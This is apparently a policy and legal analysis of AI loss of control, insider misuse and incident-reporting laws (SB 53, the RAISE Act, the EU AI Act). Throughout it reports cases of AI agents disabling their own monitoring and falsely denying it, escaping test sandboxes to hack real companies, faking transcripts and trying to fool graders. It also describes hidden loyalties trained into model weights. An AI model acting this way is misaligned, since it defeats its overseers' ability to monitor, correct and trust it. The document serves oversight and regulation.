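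Anyone who can read the system prompt can find and delete an instruction to be loyal to a particular person. A loyalty trained into the weights would be much harder to find, and it would remain after the person responsible had left the company. The developer would then have a problem with the model's behaviour as well as with its staff. Because the model would pass its tests and follow ordinary orders, the developer would wrongly believe that it controlled the model.

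The Safety Report's definition excludes both a coup by an obedient AI and a hidden loyalty, because neither is outside "anyone's control". A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* writes that if AIs took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed that person the power, it would seem that "alignment is working", in the narrow sense that the AIs did what the person wanted. The commenter also argues that such a coup would make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust them and could not easily use other people to check on them. Misuse by a leader could therefore end in loss of control even under the narrowest definitions.

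### A company acting within its own rules

The last kind of misuse is allowed under the company's own rules. With its board's approval, a developer might use its best model to influence elections or to outcompete firms in one industry after another. Whether this counts as misuse depends on whether the public has any say over what the developer does.

The public may not know when insiders misuse a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that when a company releases a model, outsiders can see problems and press the company to fix them. Outsiders can't see these problems when a model is deployed only internally, and most AI rules apply mainly once a company releases a system.

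A developer could also pull ahead of everyone else without outsiders noticing. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a rough calculation. Suppose better methods normally make AI training three times as efficient each year, and a company uses its internal AI to raise this to nine times. Training then becomes three times as efficient in six months, because 9<sup>1/2</sup> = 3, so the company makes a normal year's progress in half the time. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would make training 27 times as efficient each year, and the company would make a normal year's progress in four months. In both cases the gains come from software, so the company would not have to buy extra chips or build data centres that outsiders might notice.

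Stix and colleagues worry that a company in this position could acquire abilities usually reserved for states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without democratic checks. A government that came to depend on one company's AI for important decisions could also gradually hand over power to that company without anyone planning a coup.

These scenarios concern future systems, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely they are. They recommend that companies set up a board and a team to oversee internal deployment, and make rules about who may use which model for what. An independent oversight board could stop an executive who breaks those rules, but it would be much less use against a company whose leaders, board and staff all want the same thing.

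### Actual control and legitimate control

Taken together, these cases support an argument that "the developer is in control" is not enough to show that an AI system is under proper control. The argument has five premises:

1. A model can obey someone whose purpose nobody with authority has approved.
2. "The developer" is a group of people, so it can seem to be in control when only one employee or executive is.
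3. Each of those people has limited authority. The limits come from company rules, contracts and the law.
4. Someone can exceed those limits without the model disobeying and without any weights leaving the company.
5. The victims can suffer as much as if nobody had been in control of the model.

If all five are true, a definition meant to protect anyone besides the developer has to cover both legitimate control (who is entitled to direct the system, and for what) and actual control (who is able to direct it).

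The insider case establishes the first, second and fourth premises. The fifth depends on how capable the model is, but it is hard to dispute in principle, because a hospital loses the same data whether a person or an AI chose to attack it. People disagree mainly about the third. Almost everyone accepts that company rules and laws limit what an employee may do, but it is much less clear what limits a company that breaks no law, or a government that can change the law.

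One objection is that this argument turns a security term into a political one. A security team can check whether a login is valid or whether a file has moved, but it has no test for legitimacy. If loss of control included illegitimate control, people could accuse any company or government they opposed of having lost control of AI. The term would then be little use in an emergency, when officials need to agree quickly on what has happened.

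The objection is strong against the broadest version of the argument. Even Stix and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, treat a company's accumulation of power as a separate problem that could arise "even absent loss of control". But the objection proves less than it seems, because security teams already rely on judgements about authority. Every list of authorised users reflects somebody's decision about who may do what. When a written company rule forbids a use, checking whether an employee broke it is a routine compliance task rather than a political judgement.

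A reasonable compromise is to count a use as unauthorised only if it breaks a specific rule in a company policy, a contract or a law. That would cover the employee, the contractor, the infiltrator and the rule-breaking leader. It would leave out a company that acts lawfully but against the public interest. Closing that gap is a job for legislators, who can write new rules, rather than for a security team. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for safeguards on risky uses out of public view as well as on public releases. Once such rules exist, breaking them would count as unauthorised use.

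### What companies could disclose

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) is a guide to the reports that developers would write about such risks. It separates the source of a danger, which can be an insider or an AI acting on its own initiative, from the resulting harm, which can be sabotage, misuse or theft. Either source can lead to any of these harms, and the table gives an example of each combination.

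| Harm | An insider might | An AI might |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of AI research | Poison training data to give the next model a hidden loyalty | Interfere with the training of its successor |
| Catastrophic misuse | Plan a large cyberattack with a model that has no safety filters | Start such an attack itself |
| Theft of weights | Copy the file for a foreign government | Send out its own weights |

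Delaney and colleagues note that sabotage and misuse happen while the model is still inside the company. The developer can therefore still act if it finds out, unlike after a theft. Sabotage may be the hardest to detect because its effects can pass from one generation of models to the next.

They ask developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It should consider whether an insider or AI has the means to cause harm, the motive, and the opportunity. The comparison is with publicly available models, so a developer does not have to show that the risk is zero, only that internal use adds little to it. The section on insiders would include:

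- how much the internal model would help someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and whether it refuses clearly harmful requests even from authorised staff;
- how the company screens people for high-risk jobs, and every known violation of its security rules, malicious or not;
- roughly how many people can query, retrain or copy the model, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters;
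- whether the company logs every interaction and looks for unusual patterns;
- any security breaches and how the company handled them.

Delaney and colleagues suggest a report every three months, and an update within 14 days if something undermines the safety case. These deadlines are short because internal models can be in use for some time before the public hears of them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months.

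The information about insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since details of a company's defences would help someone trying to get round them. This is sensible, but it means the public would learn least about the risk that comes from people. The public would have to rely on regulators to understand the annex and act on it, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the value of reporting depends on regulators' ability to do so.

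The scheme only partly covers the insider case. Searching one company's network for weaknesses is probably too small to count as catastrophic misuse, which the guide illustrates with bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks. It would belong in the list of rule violations only if the developer had discovered it. A more serious gap concerns company leaders, who count as employees but aren't singled out in any of the suggested disclosures. An executive who was misusing a model might also have to approve the report. The scheme also doesn't cover a company acting within its own rules, because no insider has gone against the company.

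### When an agent mistakes an instruction for permission

An AI agent can also mistake the ability to do something for permission to do it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the cases arose during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

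OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is harder to describe as benign, because users who rely on an agent's account of its work may not discover what it has done.

Whatever the cause, these were not cases of internal misuse, because nothing suggests that the users wanted less monitoring. If a user with no authority over monitoring had deliberately told an agent to switch off the monitor, that would have been internal misuse, with the agent as the tool. The same instruction would have been legitimate if it had come from the security team as part of planned maintenance. The change to the software could be the same in all these cases, so investigators would have to know who asked for what, and whether they were entitled to.

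The agents mistakenly treated authority over a task as authority over everything the task involved. Clearer instructions would help, but every user would have to remember to give them. It would be more reliable for the company to reserve decisions about monitoring for named people and prevent agents from changing it without their approval.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The agents' users and OpenAI presumably agreed that monitoring should stay on. The dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, was harder to settle because the two sides disagreed about who could set limits on the model's use.

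The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026 to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered their removal within 180 days.

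Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for its speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes measures that went well beyond cancelling a contract, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. It calls the government's record justifying these measures "slim".

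On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk for the department. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic and the department worried about opposite failures of control, and more control for Anthropic meant less for the department. In Anthropic's view, a department that used Claude for mass surveillance would be an authorised user pursuing a forbidden purpose, and the contract was a way to prevent that. The department worried that a supplier might restrict or change a system that soldiers depended on. Thayer (2026), who supported the department in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of essential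 AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

If a definition considers only the developer, then a developer that can modify its model and limit its use is in control. The customer may see the same facts as a loss of control. A definition that covers authorisation therefore has to specify whose authority counts when a developer, a customer and a government all claim it. Written rules do not settle this dispute, because the sides disagreed about what the contract should include.

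The appeals ruling doesn't settle who ought to control a military AI in other cases either. The court was deciding a narrower question, whether the department had enough support for its conclusion under a 2018 procurement law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. They also stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box".

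That concern applies to every advanced model, and the developer has influence over any model that it trains and updates as the supplier. Anthropic's case differed because the department no longer trusted the company after it refused the new terms. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels and chosen another supplier without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

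## Legal definitions and when an incident must be reported

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Under all four laws, the duty to report depends mainly on how much harm has already occurred. A developer can therefore lose control of a model's behaviour or weights without a clear duty to tell the authorities.

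### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which it calls frontier models. Any of the following is a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
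- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;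 or evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The other three require a death, an injury or a disaster.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control", although a developer may need a definition to know whether it must report an incident. Suppose a hospital's AI system ignores its instructions and gives a patient a fatal dose of a drug, and staff switch it off a minute later. As with the deleted database, this would count as loss of control on a broad reading of the EU Code's wording but not under the Safety Report's definition.

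The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some harms caused with a model that follows its user's instructions. If the employee in the insider case used the model to carry out a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage, and supervised it at every step, the attack would apparently not qualify because it had meaningful human oversight. The definition would still cover an insider who used the model to help make a biological weapon, because that part applies regardless of human oversight.

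The theft of weights is not reportable in itself. It becomes reportable if someone later dies or is injured as a result, but the developer cannot monitor a stolen copy and may never learn that it was involved. The value of the weights makes no difference. A leading model's weights could be worth more than $1 billion, and SB 53 counts intangible property, but the damage has to come from an incident in which the model acts, and the model takes no action when someone copies its weights.

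The whistleblower part of SB 53 has a separate definition, which also includes weight theft that causes damage to or loss of property. This definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those whose work involves the risk of such incidents. It doesn't add to what the company must report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now lists the same four kinds of incident in almost the same words (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, report that Illinois's SB 315 defines the term identically.

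### Deadlines and penalties

The three laws differ more in how quickly a developer must report and what it risks by staying silent.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency and the attorney general |
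| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation |
| Start of the law | In force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, though reporting may start in 2028 |

The Illinois deadlines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York penalties come from a bill summary on BillTrack50. The Illinois penalty comes from Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, which described the bill before the governor signed it.

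Two law firms describe the start of incident reporting in Illinois differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin on January 1, 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the law takes effect a year earlier and that many of its duties begin in 2028.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also uses reasonable belief. The difference matters when some staff see the warning signs weeks before the company's leaders understand them, as happened at OpenAI. Under California's wording, the company could argue that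 it had discovered nothing until somebody recognised the events as a critical safety incident.

Every frontier developer has to report, but under SB 53 California can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The $1 million penalty is small for these companies, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

A report can be very short. California's reporting form has to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised annual summary for the legislature and the governor.

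Members of the public can also submit reports, so Hugging Face could itself have told the state about the breach. But the office only has to review reports from developers.

### What the earlier drafts covered

Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act counted the theft of weights even if nobody was hurt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the California bill as it stood in July 2025, two months before the governor signed it.

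| | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or change or theft of, weights | Any unauthorised case | Only if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any case outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
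| People killed or seriously hurt in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks that can count towards a catastrophe | Those a model conducts or assists | Those with no meaningful human oversight |

The final law is broader than the July draft only in the number of victims. Under the draft, the developer in the copied-weights case would have had to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. The $2 billion attack by a supervising insider would also have counted, because the model assisted in it.

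By September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was describing a bill that covered weight theft only if it resulted in death or injury. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also identifies this condition as a late amendment. The July analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill was changed. It is unclear how much their objections contributed to this amendment.

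The committee had also proposed that developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. This would have given the state direct information about one part of control, but the final law does not require this disclosure.

The original RAISE Act was broader still. The New York State Senate's earlier text listed a frontier model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", and the theft, inadvertent release or escape of its weights. The National Law Review's summary adds critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. Any such incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the harm did not have to occur.

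This is the only state text with a category for each of the three test cases. In the breach, a model acted on its own and controls failed. The thief took the weights, and the employee's use was unauthorised. The employee's case would be the hardest to bring within the law, because searching one company's network for weaknesses may not show an increased risk of critical harm.

### The Hugging Face breach, element by element

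Arnold and Llerena analysed the breach under the state laws in July 2026, before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require harm. They found that the deception clause would apply only if several elements were present at once, and that each element was uncertain.

The incident meets the legal definition only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, because the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. Another interpretation was that the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

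METR later found that some agents faked transcript entries and many tried to fool a grader, which strengthens the case for deception. But the grader did not exist, and someone would still have to decide whether fooling a grader counts as subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena considered this requirement arguably met. ExploitGym was supposed to elicit hacking of an assigned target in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had not designed it to produce an attack on a real company.

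They thought the remaining element, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes an AI system more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. An attack with limited financial damage and no injuries is also far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and both occurred in July. The deception clause requires evidence of increased risk, not a catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that there was good evidence of increased risk when about 700 agents broke into a company and their developer didn't notice for a week.

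California officials disagreed with that conclusion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the breach below SB 53's reporting threshold. Covino and colleagues also thought it likely fell below the thresholds in all three states.

### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

In the EU, a serious incident occurs when an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, according to law firm Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary of the European Commission's draft guidance. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* lists these as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

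This definition is broader than the American one in some ways. It has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion, and serious property damage is enough even if no one is injured. But some harm has to occur, and the list does not include the theft of weights or the loss of control over a system.

The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers one of them, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in courts or school admissions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has delayed the obligations for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

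Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include the most capable models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to report relevant information to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the maximum fine for failing to report as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

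Article 55 also requires these providers to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. This duty applies whether or not an incident occurs. In the copied-weights case, the developer might have breached this duty by protecting the file inadequately, even if the theft did not meet the definition of a serious incident.

### The Code of Practice's deadlines

The EU's Code of Practice gives "without undue delay" a more exact meaning. Developers that sign it agree to send a first report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

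- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

They also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

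The deadline for reporting stolen weights is shorter than the one for reporting a death. This makes sense if the first report is meant to prevent further harm, since a thief can make more copies every day. The Code's security commitments also reflect the difficulty of recalling copies, since they exempt a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

The Code clearly covers the copied-weights case, which the AI Act's own list of outcomes does not. But the Code is voluntary, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. Fischer and Presta (2026) add in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A developer that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the theft until the stolen model caused harm.

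### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Without this exemption, a university group could be subject to product rules for an experiment it never meant to release.

The exemption fits frontier developers poorly because some of their most dangerous work, such as testing how well a model can hack, happens before release. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test by guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Soares adds that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend to incidents like these.

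Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory. It would be a stretch to apply it to agents that were never supposed to leave their sandbox, so the phrase probably does not bring a test back under the Act when its agents start attacking real companies.

### Two European readings of the breach

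European analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. *Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story* (Küsters, 2026), published by the Centre for European Policy, concludes that it probably did not. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so Article 2(8) excluded the test. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

Küsters considers this gap structural, because the most demanding evaluations always come before release. Aviation handles the problem better, because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents in pre-release tests, either through the Code or through guidance on Article 55.

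In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the breach but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

The involvement of two models favours their conclusion. Küsters's argument fits the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exemption for work before release would not obviously cover it. However, the research model accounted for nearly all of the attacking agents. If the breach is reportable only because Sol took part, an identical attack by the research model alone would not be reportable.

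Even if the exemption does not apply, the breach must be reported only if it is a serious incident. Fischer and Presta observe that the definition arguably excludes the breach because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The non-binding guidelines suggest that it does qualify, since breaking into another company's servers is certainly a cybersecurity breach.

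OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. Its report therefore does not settle whether the law required one.

### The three test cases under each law

For the results below, we assume that New York's and Illinois's reporting duties are already in force. We also assume that the developer in the two hypothetical cases does business in each place and has signed the EU Code.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Copied-weights case | Insider case |
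|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Probably reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| RAISE Act, original text | Probably reportable | Probably reportable | Possibly reportable |
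| EU AI Act, wording alone | Disputed | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| EU Code of Practice | Reportable within 5 days, unless the research exemption applies | Reportable within 5 days | Probably not reportable |

The breach is "probably reportable" under California's July draft because the draft covered loss of control that causes damage to money or property, and Hugging Face presumably had to pay for an investigation and repairs. The developer could still dispute whether it had lost control, since the draft did not define "loss of control" either.

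The copied-weights case does not meet the AI Act's definition because no AI system malfunctioned and the theft has not yet led to any of the four outcomes. The research exemption does not apply because the developer already sells the model. Under the Code, the five days would begin only when the developer learned of the theft, a month after it happened.

Current laws barely cover the insider case. The employee never touched the weights file, and the deception clauses cover only deception by a model, while here the employee, not the model, deceived the company. The internal model may also never have been on the EU market, in which case the Article 55 duty might not apply to it.

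### Reporting without harm or proof of deception

The case for requiring reports before harm occurs is that they can give the government information it would otherwise lack. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If an AI system killed 50 people, the government would find out even without a required report. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law limited to events of that kind would give the government little new information.

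They make a related objection to the deception clause. Investigators often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event shows increased risk, until they have collected a lot of information. Under the law, developers therefore need to answer these questions before they send the report that is meant to help answer them.

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm. Deception would still be enough to require a report, but an incident could be reportable without it. More generally, they would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security. Agencies would have limited powers to adjust the list as they learned more.

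GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* similarly says that reporting should cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules about which data developers must preserve. These measures would matter even where reporting is compulsory, because the EU does not require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons from incidents with other developers.

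Recent voluntary disclosures have been slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incidents, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

A trigger also needs to be something staff can recognise while an incident is under way. In their suggested questions for Congress, Covino and colleagues ask how often agents have acted outside their authorised boundary, such as by escaping a sandbox, entering a system without permission, obtaining credentials that nobody issued to them, disabling monitoring or changing their own permissions. These actions are a useful starting point because logs can often show whether one of them happened, without anyone having to work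 out what the agent intended.

Such a rule could have made a difference in 2026. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. If that had started California's 15-day clock, the state would have received a report in mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone at OpenAI would have had to describe the problem to an outsider who could ask about it, though the report alone would not have stopped the attack.

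Covino and colleagues' list concerns the actions of agents, so it would not cover the other two test cases. A complete rule would need separate triggers for unauthorised copying of weights and for serious unauthorised use by a person, both of which the original RAISE Act had.

### The costs of broader reporting

The most obvious drawback is over-reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident report that developers submit. If it received one for each of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating this autumn, it could easily miss the few that needed a quick response.

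Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for many events and rapid notice only for the most severe. California already has a suitable channel for periodic reports, because large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers could add a count of minor escapes to these summaries and report a theft or an attack on an outside company immediately.

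Reporting also burdens staff who are trying to contain an incident. A developer could have to notify three states and the EU about the same event, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. However, the first notice can be brief, and Arnold and Llerena would let companies provide the details after the emergency. SB 53 also allows California to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. This would reduce duplication if such a standard existed.

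The hardest objection to broader reporting is that it could discourage testing. A company that looks for dangerous behaviour will find more of it than one that doesn't, and may have more to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do risk assessments badly or not at all if a duty applies only when they carry one out and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. They favour minimum requirements, and would let companies anonymise and combine some reports. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which spare companies some of the consequences if they report early and candidly.

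A safe harbour could also protect a careless company from a penalty it deserved. It would be easier to justify for a company that reported an escape before anyone was hurt than for one that reported an attack after the victim had discovered it.

Much of the effect on testing also depends on when the duty to report begins. A developer should be able to make a model attack a simulated bank inside a sandbox without filing a report each time, since that is the purpose of the test. Once the model reaches a real bank, the developer has less reason to keep the result private, and the bank has a strong reason to know. Requiring a report only when a model leaves the test environment would protect most ordinary testing, and would be simpler to apply than SB 53's standard, which depends on what an evaluation was "designed to elicit".

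### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no AI breakout had yet clearly met the states' definition.

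There is some pressure to broaden SB 53. Pho reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, now regards the narrower law as a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), which the company had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

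SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". Changing what counts as an incident would probably take a new law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the breach in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November, Bonta sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The public already knew about this breach. A lawsuit can punish a company and bring out documents, but it is much less useful for incidents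 that nobody has disclosed.

Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the breach insufficient and began looking into the incident. Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on November 24 that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. These investigations could be the first real test of how far the research exemption reaches.

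No U.S. federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines loss of control very broadly, but it is mainly about testing advanced systems. It has not passed and will lapse if Congress does not act before the current term ends in early January. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for sharing information about models before release. Covino and colleagues want the government to clarify that the order applies as soon as a developer starts using a model internally.

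The newest federal commitments are also voluntary. In September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Unless those standards require notifying the government, an auditor could learn of an escape that is never reported to any public authority.

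## Accounting for weights on the nuclear model

A developer can only report a theft it knows about, and in the copied-weights case nobody at the company notices for a month. Nuclear plants have a routine for discovering thefts that nobody saw. They record how much uranium and plutonium they should have, measure how much they actually have, and investigate if the two figures differ by too much. Several writers have proposed borrowing parts of this routine for AI.

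### How nuclear accounting works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes how an operator divides its plant into material balance areas. In each area, the operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that goes in or out, and all the material inside when necessary.

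At the start of a period, the operator takes a physical inventory, which means measuring all the material on hand. It then records every receipt and removal. The opening stock plus receipts minus removals is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. At the end of the period the operator measures again, and the difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

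Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of material, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. Its records show 90 kg. Staff measure 89.2 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.8 kg.

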